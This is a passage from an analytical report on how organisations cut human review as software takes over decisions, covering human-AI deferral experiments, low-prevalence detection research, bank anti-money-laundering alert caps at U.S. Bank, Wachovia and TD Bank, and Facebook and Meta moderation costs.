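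When GPT-4o's probability estimate was 0.5, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o. When the estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than if they had copied its answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore calculated that GPT-4o should decide those confident cases alone and people should decide the rest. In September 2024 they tested this division and four other arrangements on 2,000 new participants.

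| Who decided | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the software's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| People, with a simplified three-level estimate | 72.5% |
| Software alone | 73.3% |
| Software when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| Software when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Automating the confident cases improved accuracy and cut the number of statements that people had to check by more than half, so this fall in human review was clearly justified. The confidence threshold was only about 0.7, far below the company's 0.95, because the threshold rule sends fewer cases to weak reviewers, and these reviewers got roughly a third of the borderline statements wrong. Someone who compared the two thresholds without knowing how good the reviewers were would probably worry about the wrong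 operator.

Participants did badly on the confident cases mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to weight the software's estimate properly would have added 0.1. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the software rated it as certainly true than when the rating favored neither answer. But these participants were amateurs. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found that professional radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but gave too little weight to the software, so bank investigators or claims examiners might also behave differently from amateurs.

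*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also reports that splitting cases by confidence beat either people or software working alone, here in checking sentences written by AI. But its raters relied too much on the software when they saw its verdict and confidence, and the results were best when they saw only search results and excerpts of evidence. Both studies found that splitting cases helps, but their findings differ on how people respond to advice. If a company's reviewers also rely too much on the software's verdict, they will rarely overturn it, and a manager may take the low overturn rate as proof that review is unnecessary.

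Agarwal and colleagues chose their split to maximize accuracy, without counting the cost of review. They later estimated that the most accurate split with GPT-4o sends 45.5% of statements to people and is 2.3 percentage points more accurate than full automation, so it takes about 20 reviews to prevent one error. At the running example's $2 per review, preventing an error costs about $40. A company that loses less than $40 from an average error would have reason to review fewer cases than the most accurate split requires.

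### A new model under the same threshold

In an August 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a newer model replaced GPT-4o and the range of scores that goes to people stayed the same. They collected new scores for 5,000 statements and combined them with the accuracy people had shown in 2024. The results are therefore predictions rather than findings from a new experiment with people.

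| Model and source of its score | Accuracy of software alone | Accuracy of the best split | Share sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from the probabilities it gave the words "true" and "false" | 73.3% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked to state a probability | 67.5% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to state a probability | 80.4% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to state a probability, with web search | 86.4% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

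With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the share of decisions that people review falls by more than two thirds and accuracy rises by 11 percentage points. The better model justifies that reduction. The remaining human review also improves accuracy less. The paper estimates that it adds 0.4 percentage points to the accuracy of full automation, which works out to about 35 reviews, or $70, for each error prevented. Having people decide every case with the model's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

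The second row is more worrying. The model is still GPT-4o, and only the way of obtaining its score has changed. The share sent to people falls by 12 points, but the accuracy of the whole arrangement also falls, by 5 points. An operator who watched only the deferral rate could easily mistake this for progress. The scores were calibrated in both cases, so calibration doesn't prevent the problem. Agarwal and colleagues note that models often round the probabilities they state, which adds noise. Rounding probably gives easy and hard statements the same score, and if that score falls just outside the range for review, people see none of them.

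Uncalibrated scores are even riskier, because an operator who doesn't re-measure accuracy at the old threshold can't tell whether a new model is more accurate or only more confident.

Even a re-measurement can be inaccurate if its answer key contains mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous answer in the database. Twenty cases is a small sample, but if the proportion held, Sol's real error rate would be closer to 5% than 14%. The predicted gain from human review is only 0.4 points, so mistakes in the answer key could create or hide it.

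### When problem cases are rare

Reviewers also get worse at finding problems when there are few to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the best-known result, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The task was an artificial version of baggage screening, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards.

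Researchers have proposed several reasons why people miss rare targets. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people sometimes get into the habit of answering "nothing there" too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a study of 60 participants, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% and in 50% of trials, and attributed most misses to wandering attention.

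People's tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarizes attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. The only method that raised detection was inserting short runs with many targets and telling people how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Rewards may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. If these results carry over to office work, giving hurried reviewers more time would not be enough to restore their accuracy.

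The rarity of errors matters most in audits. Suppose the company audits a random sample of 10,000 automated cases, and the software decided 100 of them, or 1%, wrongly. Targets were equally rare when Wolfe's participants missed 30% of them. If the auditors also missed 30% and raised no false alarms, they would find 70 mistakes and report an error rate of 0.7%, so even an honest audit would underestimate the company's errors.

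The same finding supports a more selective queue. Reviewers who receive only doubtful cases will encounter mistakes more often, which should keep them more alert. An operator who raises an alert threshold can fairly claim this benefit, but has to weigh it against the real problems that no longer raise an alert. The size of the benefit in practice is uncertain, because looking for a knife in an X-ray image is quite different from reading a customer's payment history.

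### Fraud alerts and a fixed number of reviewers

Fraud teams usually have more alerts than they can investigate. Few public datasets show how several analysts would each decide the same cases, so researchers have built artificial ones. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) introduced a synthetic dataset of bank account fraud with decisions by 50 simulated analysts, who differ in their biases and in which features of a case they respond to. The dataset includes limits on how many cases the analysts can take, and Alves compared methods of assigning cases across 300 test scenarios.

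*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) tests a system that divides alerts between software and a team of nine simulated analysts. The system estimates how likely the software and each analyst are to decide a given alert correctly. It then assigns all the alerts together to minimize the total cost of errors while keeping every analyst within a set workload. It performed about as well as existing methods or better in every scenario, and reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. An operator short of analysts can therefore recover some of the loss by assigning cases more carefully before automating more of them.

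Alves and colleagues also identify a risk in some methods of learning to defer. These methods train the software together with the rule that picks cases for people, and they don't penalize the software for mistakes on cases it will hand over. The software can then specialize in the cases it keeps, but if analysts become unavailable, it also has to decide the cases its training neglected. Alves and colleagues therefore argue for training the two parts separately. If they are right, a staff cut does more damage under such a system than under one with a plain confidence threshold, and the extra damage can't be predicted from accuracy figures measured before the cut.

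The workload limits in these studies are inputs, like the number of reviewers in Lykouris and Weng's model, so the studies can't show how real managers choose a team's size. The simulated analysts make mistakes that depend on the alert's features, whereas real analysts may also hurry as their backlog grows.

### People who set their own alert threshold

In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2010) tested whether people can choose a good threshold themselves. They asked 72 engineering students to run a simulated quality check, in which a signal turned red if a product seemed faulty and green if it seemed sound. The students decided whether to make or discard each product, and the signal was their only evidence. They also set the threshold at which the signal turned red, and could change it after every ten products.

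Botzer and colleagues varied the share of faulty products between 15% and 85%, and set the penalties at 120 points for a missed fault and 50 for a false alarm, or the reverse. Students chose the threshold for alerts, which was measured on a logarithmic scale from −4 to 4, with higher values giving fewer alerts. When false alarms carried the larger penalty, the best threshold rose by 1.7 units, but the students raised theirs by less than 0.5. They adapted better to changes in the share of faulty products, moving the threshold by about 1.9 units on average when the ideal change was 3.5.

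One group of students could see how often a red or green signal would be correct at any setting they considered. They adjusted almost ideally for the share of faulty products and lost an average of 8.67 points per product, compared with 11.75 for students without extra information. But they responded to the penalties as weakly as the other students did. A second experiment with 57 students gave similar results. Many students said they had aimed for about 95% certainty about one kind of outcome and 85% about another, targets that don't take the penalties for errors into account.

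The students set their thresholds too close to the middle whichever error carried the larger penalty, and they had no general preference for fewer alerts. When missed faults carried the larger penalty, their average threshold was near 0 and the best average was −0.85, so they raised too few alerts. When false alarms did, their average was 0.46 and the best was 0.85, so they raised too many. In fraud detection, where a miss often costs more than a false alarm, staying too close to the middle would leave too many cases unseen. It would also make operators slow to raise the threshold when investigating alerts became more expensive.

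Botzer and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Lehto and colleagues in which participants moved the threshold the wrong way about 30% of the time. Botzer and colleagues recommend calculating the threshold from a formula and setting it automatically where possible. That would remove the sluggishness, but the formula requires a figure for the cost of an error, and a company that counts only the errors it has recorded will still automate too much.

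### From a cost target to a threshold

The datasets support the claim that errors rise as coverage grows. The evidence on rare targets makes it plausible that even auditors would miss many of those errors. Much less evidence supports the link between a cost target and the threshold.

None of these studies varies a manager's cost target and measures what happens to the threshold. Botzer and colleagues come closest, because the students in their experiment chose the threshold and had money at stake, but the experiment varied the penalties for errors. Looking into an alert cost the students nothing, and nobody told them to get through more products with fewer checks. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers set the threshold themselves, with accuracy as the only goal.

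People who respond so weakly to penalties may well respond much more strongly to a cost target, particularly if their bonus or their job depends on it. The target is a single number, and a manager can check every month whether the team has met it. People can misjudge the importance of a penalty without noticing, because it is only one of several things they are considering.

The experiments also don't test the lack of feedback that, in theory, would keep a bad threshold in place. Botzer's students learned within seconds whether each decision was right and how many points they had lost, even when the signal was green, and they still set the threshold badly. A bank that raises its alert threshold gets no such feedback on the payments that no longer trigger alerts. Its choices could be worse than the students', but to measure how much worse, an experiment would have to hide some of the errors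 from participants.

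## Bank enforcement records: alert limits set by the number of investigators

Some American banks put their staff under the cost pressure that the experiments left out. Regulators later punished these banks for failing to look properly for money laundering, and obtained memos that show managers choosing how many cases people would review. One bank's memos also show what the managers knew about the cases nobody reviewed.

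### From a payment to a suspicious activity report

American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, even if they only have reason to suspect a crime. A bank generally has 30 days from noticing the activity to file a *suspicious activity report*. Police and prosecutors use these reports to open investigations and trace money.

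A large bank can't have people read every payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Information* (2024), a document charging the parent company of TD Bank, explains the usual arrangement. Software checks transactions against rules, which banks call scenarios. A rule might look for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, because banks have to report larger cash transactions to the government. If one or more transactions meet a rule's conditions, the software raises an alert. An analyst then decides whether the activity was suspicious and, if so, whether to investigate further or file a report.

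Transactions that raise no alert go through without anyone reviewing them. The bank pays investigators to review each alert, but a missed case costs it nothing unless a regulator finds out.

### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, began using a monitoring program called SearchSpace in 2004. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) describes the two tools the bank ran on it. Security Blanket scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, added up the scores for each account, and raised alerts on the accounts with the highest totals. Queries were rules for detecting particular signs of suspicious activity.

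On the vendor's recommendation, the bank set Security Blanket to raise a fixed number of alerts a month instead of an alert on every account above a certain score. A fixed number has the same effect as the fixed review budget in the running example. As the bank grows, an account needs a higher score to trigger an alert, so people no longer review some accounts that would once have triggered one.

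U.S. Bank also lowered its number of alerts. Its Security Blanket monitoring system raised 1,500 alerts a month in 2004 and 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank also had 22 queries, and it capped the number of alerts from the six that raised the most. According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), the fixed monthly limits were in place from at least 2009 to July 2014.

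Another setting, the 90-day rule, stopped queries from raising a new alert on any account that had already had one in the past 90 days. Such a rule can spare investigators from reviewing the same account twice, but U.S. Bank applied it no matter how suspicious the new activity looked, and even if the earlier alert had led to a report. According to FinCEN, a 2013 review of three sample queries concluded that the rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a figure of up to 6,000, from a consultant who also looked at three queries.

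For much of this period, the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators, and it added more only when it acquired other banks. In 2012 it had about 30 investigators and more than $340 billion in assets. By 2007, an employee had written that the number of query alerts the staff worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and called this a risk. In a December 2009 memo, the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work told the chief compliance officer that the staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and projected a 47% rise in alerts and a 123% rise in inquiries from law enforcement. In April 2010 the same officer asked to discuss hiring. According to FinCEN, the chief compliance officer instead limited monitoring to what the existing staff could handle.

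The number of cases the bank reviewed tracked the number of reviewers even as volume grew, as expected if budgets determine review. The bank could not have shown that better software justified the lower limits, because nobody independent had tested the software. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main supervisor, had asked for an independent test, but the manager who ran SearchSpace wrote the evaluation and had a colleague sign it. The manager told the colleague that an outside review would cost at least "tens of thousands" and that this arrangement would do until someone forced the bank to change it.

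### Testing just below the limit

U.S. Bank did have one good check, *below-threshold testing*, in which investigators review a sample of cases that just missed the alert limit as if they were ordinary alerts. If hardly any lead to a report, the limit is probably safe and the bank might even raise it. If many do, the bank should lower it. The testing takes little work because misses are likely to be common just below the limit, so a small sample can be enough. The bank can't use the results to estimate how many suspicious cases the whole system misses, because cases further below the limit are probably less suspicious.

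The bank began running these tests on its queries in 2007. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. In its complaint, the Justice Department reported average rates of 30% to 80% for the same tests. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds so that investigators would see more of these cases. In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests and kept the caps.

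FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped testing because the tests kept revealing a problem it was not fixing. The 2009 memo supports this reading, since it warned that a regulator could easily argue that the results should lead to more alerts. A bank that doesn't act on its test results creates a record of its own failure, so if it doesn't intend to hire more investigators, it has a reason to stop testing, especially when the tests work well.

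Later checks measured in different ways what the limits had hidden.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own tests, reported in November 2011 | Transactions just below the query limits | 50% on average led to a report |
| Consultant, 2014 | 68 accounts below the query limits in 2013 | 38% productive or potentially productive |
| Consultant, 2014 | 97 accounts below the Security Blanket limit | 21.7% productive or potentially productive |
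| Consultant's estimate | A Security Blanket limit of 1,000 a month instead of 500, from April 2006 to December 2008 | 561 more reports |
| Reviews of past transactions after a 2015 order | 24,179 new alerts, including some on matters other than the limits | 2,121 late reports |

The consultant counted an account as productive or potentially productive if the unusual activity had no reasonable explanation. This standard is looser than the one for filing a report, so the consultant's percentages are hard to compare with the bank's own.

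The bank's best defence is the estimate for Security Blanket. Raising the limit by 500 alerts a month for 33 months would have meant 16,500 more alerts, or about 29 reviews for each additional report. A bank could reasonably argue that this is a poor use of scarce investigators. But U.S. Bank also capped the queries, where its own tests suggest that investigators would have needed only about two reviews per additional report. By the same reasoning, it should have moved investigators to the queries, where the next review was far more likely to find something.

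### The late reports and the penalties

In October 2015 U.S. Bank agreed to an OCC order, under which it reviewed past transactions and filed 2,121 late reports covering more than $700 million. The alert limits did not cause all of the late reports. Another 431 concerned Western Union money transfers, which the bank had not monitored when the sender wasn't a customer, and a further 162 concerned high-risk customers and cash services.

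FinCEN attributes the remaining 1,528 reports, which covered more than $318 million, to alert suppression. Of these, 987 came from reviews of several six-month periods between July 2012 and June 2014, when at least some of the caps were in force. The other 541 came from a review of the queries covering September 2015 to February 2016, after the caps had ended. The safer estimate of what the caps hid in the periods reviewed is therefore 987, although that count also reflects some wider queries.

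These periods were only part of the five years or more that the caps lasted, so a full review would have found more. But a suspicious activity report records a suspicion and doesn't prove a crime. A bank under a regulator's order also has good reason to file whenever in doubt, which may have raised the count.

Bethencourt reported in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* that the bank paid more than $613 million in fines and forfeitures. That total also covers failures unrelated to alert limits, such as thousands of inaccurate cash reports, but it is still large compared with the likely saving. If an investigator cost $150,000 a year (an invented figure), doubling a staff of 30 for five years would have cost $22.5 million. The caps would then have seemed worthwhile only if the bank put the chance of such a penalty below about 4%. A bank that had never faced a penalty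 of this kind might well have thought the chance was that low.

A fine on the bank may also do little to change a manager's choice, because the manager doesn't pay it. In March 2020 FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent the violations. FinCEN said two subordinates had told LaFontaine the caps made the system inadequate, and that the OCC had warned the bank several times about limits based on staff size. According to Bethencourt, FinCEN acknowledged that LaFontaine had obtained funding to replace the monitoring system, and it did not specify who had decided to end the below-threshold tests. A spokesman said LaFontaine was proud of his work for the bank.

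### Wachovia and the steady alert count

U.S. Bank could have learned from the earlier case of Wachovia, which FinCEN fined $110 million in March 2010 for failures between 2004 and 2008, many of which involved money sent by foreign banks and Mexican currency exchanges. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2010) found that Wachovia had capped its alerts based on the number of compliance staff available. Wachovia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

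Wachovia routinely adjusted its software to keep the number of alerts on foreign banks at around 300 a month. It handled more than six million wire transfers a month for these banks, and a supplementary system monitoring the transfers sometimes raised as few as 80 alerts. After Wachovia removed the caps in April 2009, the number of wire alerts fluctuated and at times exceeded 500. Suspicious activity should vary from month to month, so a constant number of alerts suggests that something other than risk determines it. An examiner could check for this using only the monthly totals.

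Even the alerts that people received were hard to review properly. Alerts on foreign banks contained an average of 1,400 transactions each, and some contained as many as 30,000. Closing one alert therefore counted as reviewing hundreds or thousands of transactions. Because this review was nominal, the number of alerts overstated how much people were checking.

A bank can also cut the time spent on each alert. The WBK Firm's *FINCEN and OCC Announce Civil Money Penalties Against Bank*, a law firm's summary, describes an $8 million FinCEN penalty on a bank whose analysts gave alerts too little attention. The consultancy Compliance Services Group quotes what appears to be the same order, against a Texas bank, which states that analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day. If this was each analyst's workload, an eight-hour day allowed less than five minutes per alert. The officer in charge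 also took steps to reduce the number of alerts people reviewed without analyzing the risk enough. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that a bank short of staff may cut the number of reviews and the time spent on each at the same time.

U.S. Bank kept its caps for another four years after the Wachovia penalty, although the OCC had warned it about fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff. The change came in 2014, when the head of anti-money-laundering work bypassed LaFontaine and emailed the chief risk officer about the caps. The OCC was also asking questions by June, and the chief risk officer hired a lawyer to investigate. The email and the OCC's questions both contributed to the reversal, but the public record doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

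### TD Bank kept the same rules as it grew

Wachovia and U.S. Bank set limits on alerts, while TD Bank, the tenth-largest U.S. bank, reached a similar result mainly by leaving its monitoring unchanged. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program and to launder money. ABA Banking Journal (2024) reports a combined settlement of $3.1 billion with four agencies.

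TD Bank's executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which barred year-to-year increases in budgets, including the anti-money-laundering budget. According to *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of the case, the bank added no new monitoring rules from 2014 through 2022. Its monitoring excluded domestic electronic transfers between banks, most checks and many other kinds of transaction, so 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024.

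FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that TD Bank's global head of anti-money-laundering work and the officer responsible for its American program both listed staying within the flat cost paradigm as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the order's other findings.

That pressure affected which countries the bank's alert rules covered. Internal auditors found in 2018 that the rules didn't cover every country the bank considered high-risk. Managers then approved only changes that would leave the number of alerts unchanged or reduce false positives. Staff could remove countries that were no longer high-risk, but couldn't add new ones. A later review of the rules for cash machine withdrawals found that adding all the high-risk countries would increase monthly alerts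 by more than 250%. Staff recommended updating the list and changing another setting to bring the number of alerts back down.

The bank launched Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in 2017 and later monitored it with rules designed for wire transfers. One rule required at least $10,000 in incoming transfers within five business days to trigger an alert, although Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 over 30 days. In 2020 the bank dropped a plan to add Zelle to some of its rules on terrorist financing because doing so would raise too many alerts. It planned a separate rule instead, but didn't introduce it until 2023. In late 2021 managers described developing new rules for the existing system as "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

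Investigators couldn't keep up even with the alerts they received, and in 2018 the bank had a backlog of more than 70,000. When a senior executive raised concerns in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering work responded in part by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor". The bank hired more anti-money-laundering staff in 2020, but by 2022 it had fewer than in 2020, while alerts continued to rise. It nearly doubled the staff in the six months to May 2024, after regulators had begun investigating.

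At TD Bank, the share of transactions that people reviewed could fall without anyone raising an alert threshold, because the business grew and customers took up new ways to pay while the rules and the budget stayed much the same. Such a fall is harder to notice than a cap on alerts, because no one writes a memo recording the decision or changes a setting. Much of the unmonitored 92% had never been through the software, so the bank had no scores for those transactions and could not test cases just below the threshold.

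How far the reviewed share fell is uncertain, because the orders don't give even the monitored share for each year. Cost pressure also better explains why some of the monitoring gaps lasted than why they first appeared. The bank installed its vendor's standard rules in 2008 without checking whether they suited its business, and by 2012 it knew that it monitored almost no domestic electronic transfers. It blamed technical problems for the lack of progress, and it did freeze changes to its rules during a delayed upgrade and again while it replaced the system. But cost contributed to the delay, since the bank turned down a request for more computer memory during the upgrade to save money.

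TD Bank's monitoring failures allowed three money-laundering networks to move more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, one of them with help from five employees. In 2011 managers had "paused" a rule for detecting large cash deposits in business accounts, and it stayed off for at least a decade. FinCEN found that the pause prevented more than 150 alerts on one group of customers who claimed to trade in precious metals.

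### When a bank can justify fewer alerts

Banks have good reason to raise some thresholds, because most alerts don't lead to a report. The reviews of past transactions at U.S. Bank covered areas where the bank already expected to find misses, yet they produced only about one report for every 11 alerts. An investigator who closes many harmless alerts has less time for the serious ones and, as the experiments on rare targets suggest, may become worse at spotting them. A bank that never adjusted its rules would probably catch less crime with the same staff.

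Banks call this adjustment *tuning*. In the TD Bank order, FinCEN says it should involve testing rules for both false positives and missed suspicious activity. To test an alert threshold, a bank reviews a sample of cases on each side of it. The bank can raise the threshold if the cases just above it almost never lead to a report, but should lower it if the cases just below it often do, even if that means hiring more investigators.

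Early in the period that FinCEN investigated, TD Bank concentrated on false positives and on the share of alerts that led to a report. That share can rise while the monitoring gets worse. Suppose a rule raises 1,000 alerts and 100 of them, or 10%, lead to reports. If the bank then raises the threshold, the rule might raise 400 alerts, of which 60, or 15%, lead to reports. Investigators have less to do, but the bank misses 40 cases that it used to report. The only routine figure that would reflect the loss is the number of reports, which might fall for many reasons. A 2017 review of TD Bank's system recommended attention to capturing true cases as well as avoiding false alarms.

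Regulators similarly objected that U.S. Bank had set the number of alerts to suit its staff and kept it there after its own tests showed that investigators were missing reportable cases. They did not object to the bank adjusting its thresholds. The same limit on alerts would have been much easier to defend if those tests had found only one reportable case in 100. TD Bank's policy on high-risk countries fails for a different reason. It allowed changes only if they didn't add alerts, but tuning based on risk should sometimes add them.

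These cases involve older systems that relied heavily on rules. A modern model might separate suspicious accounts from ordinary ones much better, which could justify a large cut in alerts, and a calibrated score would also let the bank estimate how many cases it was missing. The yields at U.S. Bank therefore can't be applied to a newer system. But the incentive to fit the number of alerts to the number of investigators doesn't depend on how the software produces its scores, and a bank can cap the alerts from a model that ranks accounts as easily as U.S. Bank capped those from Security Blanket.

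### Banks that weren't penalized, and fraud teams

Regulators publish detailed orders about banks whose monitoring failed. A bank that ran short of investigators and hired more, or found suspicious cases below its alert threshold and lowered it, would give regulators no reason to issue one. The orders show that cost pressure can keep review below the level the risk requires, and that managers can know this for years, but they don't show how many banks behave this way. Measuring that would require staffing figures and the results of below-threshold testing from a broad sample of banks, including ones that regulators consider well run.

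The evidence is much thinner for card and payment fraud. The orders against Wachovia, U.S. Bank and TD Bank are about money laundering and don't cover how banks staff their fraud teams or set their thresholds. The fraud studies by Alves and colleagues used simulated analysts and took team size as given. When a thief empties an account, the customer usually notices and complains, and the bank often has to refund the money. Banks therefore bear more of the loss from missed fraud than from missed laundering, which should make them less tempted to cut review too far. The temptation is probably stronger for scams in which customers are tricked into sending the money themselves, if the bank can leave them with the loss.

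## Leaked documents, insider accounts and published figures from social media companies

Like a bank that misses money laundering, a social media company suffers little from its mistakes. If its software wrongly removes a post, the author loses an audience, and if it leaves up a threat, the person threatened suffers. Most of the evidence on how much human review these companies do comes from leaked documents, anonymous employees and the companies' own statistics. This evidence is weaker than the bank records, which came from investigators who could demand files.

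### Facebook's plan to spend less on hate speech review

Facebook, now Meta, discussed these costs in an internal note of August 6, 2019, titled "Cost control: a hate speech exploration". Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission with thousands of other pages, and news organizations obtained redacted copies. The note's unnamed author called hate speech "clearly the most expensive problem" in content moderation, because Facebook needed reviewers who spoke the local language in markets worldwide.

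Aryan, Mukul and Singh reported in *As hate content spiked, cost cuts at Facebook hit its review team* (Indian Express) that Facebook was spending more than $2 million a week on reviewing hate speech. Facebook had planned to cut that cost by 15% by the end of June 2019, which at that rate would save more than $15 million a year. But Thalen wrote in *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* (Daily Dot) that the leaked note contained no dollar amounts. The two outlets may have had different copies, but the Indian Express is the only source for the $2 million figure.

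The note's author proposed reviewing fewer user reports, fewer posts that software had flagged, and fewer appeals. Staff could ignore "benign" reports, add "friction" to appeals and ask users to be "more thoughtful" before requesting another review. As at U.S. Bank, the budget was set before the amount of review. The author wrote that cost reductions were coming "no matter what we do" and asked "how far we can cut" before the team could no longer review user reports or search for hate speech proactively.

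The author also considered doing "the same work but more cheaply". English-speaking markets accounted for about 38% of spending on hate speech, so cheaper reviewers there could have saved money without reducing the number of cases people reviewed. But that would have taken a long time and depended on decisions outside the team, whereas the team could cut reviews quickly and on its own.

A company spokesperson denied that the note advocated cutting the budget for removing hate speech, denied that Facebook had made any such cuts, and said its teams had spent more hours on hate speech every year. The Indian Express asked how much Facebook spent on this review each year and how the sum had changed since 2019, but the company didn't answer. The note doesn't show that the planned 15% cut took place. Its author wrote that in the first half of 2019 the team had increased the number of actions it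 could take "while maintaining the same levels of capacity", and then called for cutting "a significant amount" of current capacity to pay for new initiatives.

Total hours can rise while people review fewer complaints, if the company moves reviewers to other work. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarizes a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Facebook cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints in 2019, and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, according to internal documents. This is the best evidence that Facebook used at least one of the note's proposals.

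Facebook had a reasonable argument for reviewing fewer reports. About three quarters of its review costs went on posts that someone had reported, and "at best 25%" of those reviews led to action. At the running example's $2 a review, each report that led to action would cost at least $8. That is worth paying if a hateful post does more than $8 of harm, but the figure is an average, and some kinds of report may almost never lead to action. Facebook could have identified those kinds by having people review a sample of the "benign" reports it meant to ignore, as banks do in below-threshold testing. Neither newspaper's account of the note mentions such a test.

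### What a company stops learning

User reports help a company find harmful posts that its software left up, and appeals help it find harmless posts that its software removed. When the company reviews fewer reports or appeals, it saves money and records fewer of the software's mistakes.

Suppose software removes 10,000 posts a day, 1,000 of them wrongly. If half of the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and reviewers restore their posts, the company records 500 mistakes, or 5% of removals. If a longer appeals form then deters half of the users who would have appealed, the company records 250 mistakes, or 2.5%. The software looks twice as accurate, although its real error rate is still 10%. Thalen puts appeals at about 11% of the money spent, so halving them would save about 5% of that money and halve the number of recorded mistakes.

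Reviewing fewer user reports distorts another common statistic, the *proactive rate*, which is the share of removed posts that the company found before any user reported them. If software finds 60 hateful posts and reviewers find another 40 through user reports, the proactive rate is 60%. If the company reviews only half as many reports and finds 20 posts that way, the rate rises to 75%, even though the company removes 80 posts instead of 100. The Wall Street Journal described a similar effect at Facebook, where the cut in complaints made AI look more successful in the company's public statistics.

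Facebook's employees had much less flattering figures. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of rule-breaking hate speech. In March 2021, another team put the figure at 3% to 5%, and estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of all content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. These estimates show that Facebook had other ways to measure what its software missed. The changes to complaints therefore misled the public more than they misled the company, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the lack of review.

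Facebook could also handle doubtful cases without human review. According to the Journal's documents, when the software wasn't certain enough to delete a post, the platform showed it to users less often and did not punish the author's account. In the running example, doubtful cases go to a reviewer. A company that demotes them instead can set a strict confidence threshold for removals and still have very high coverage.

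### Fewer removals and fewer recorded mistakes

Outsiders have long found it hard to learn how much content Meta's staff review. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) reported that Meta declined to say how many user reports no person looked at. Meta said it chose posts for human review partly by how serious a threat they seemed and how widely they might spread. Those criteria are sensible but don't show whether the company had enough reviewers for the posts that met them.

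In January 2025 Meta changed its policy to focus automated scanning on serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and to rely more on user reports for the rest. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. Under this policy, many posts stay up with no human review unless someone complains, so the number of complaints that people review matters more than before.

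Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the fall at more than 75%. Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts and 10% of those removals are wrong, which makes 1,000 mistakes. If it then removes only 2,500 posts with the same error rate, it makes 250 mistakes, which is 75% fewer, although the software is no more accurate.

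Two other figures help check whether that happened. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, doesn't improve merely because a company removes less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced worldwide data on it. Prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content, should rise if a company leaves up more harmful posts. Meta reported early in 2025 that prevalence had stayed low and largely unchanged for most problem areas. Social Media Today, however, pointed to a 20% drop in proactive detection of bullying and harassment and concluded that users were seeing more of it. The drop shows that Meta found less bullying before users reported it, but it doesn't measure how much more of it people saw.

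Over the same period, Meta began using large language models to take posts out of review queues when it was sure they didn't break the rules. This directly raises coverage, but like ignoring "benign" reports in 2019, it is hard to defend unless people check a sample of the posts taken out of the queues.

### From tests to half of human reviews

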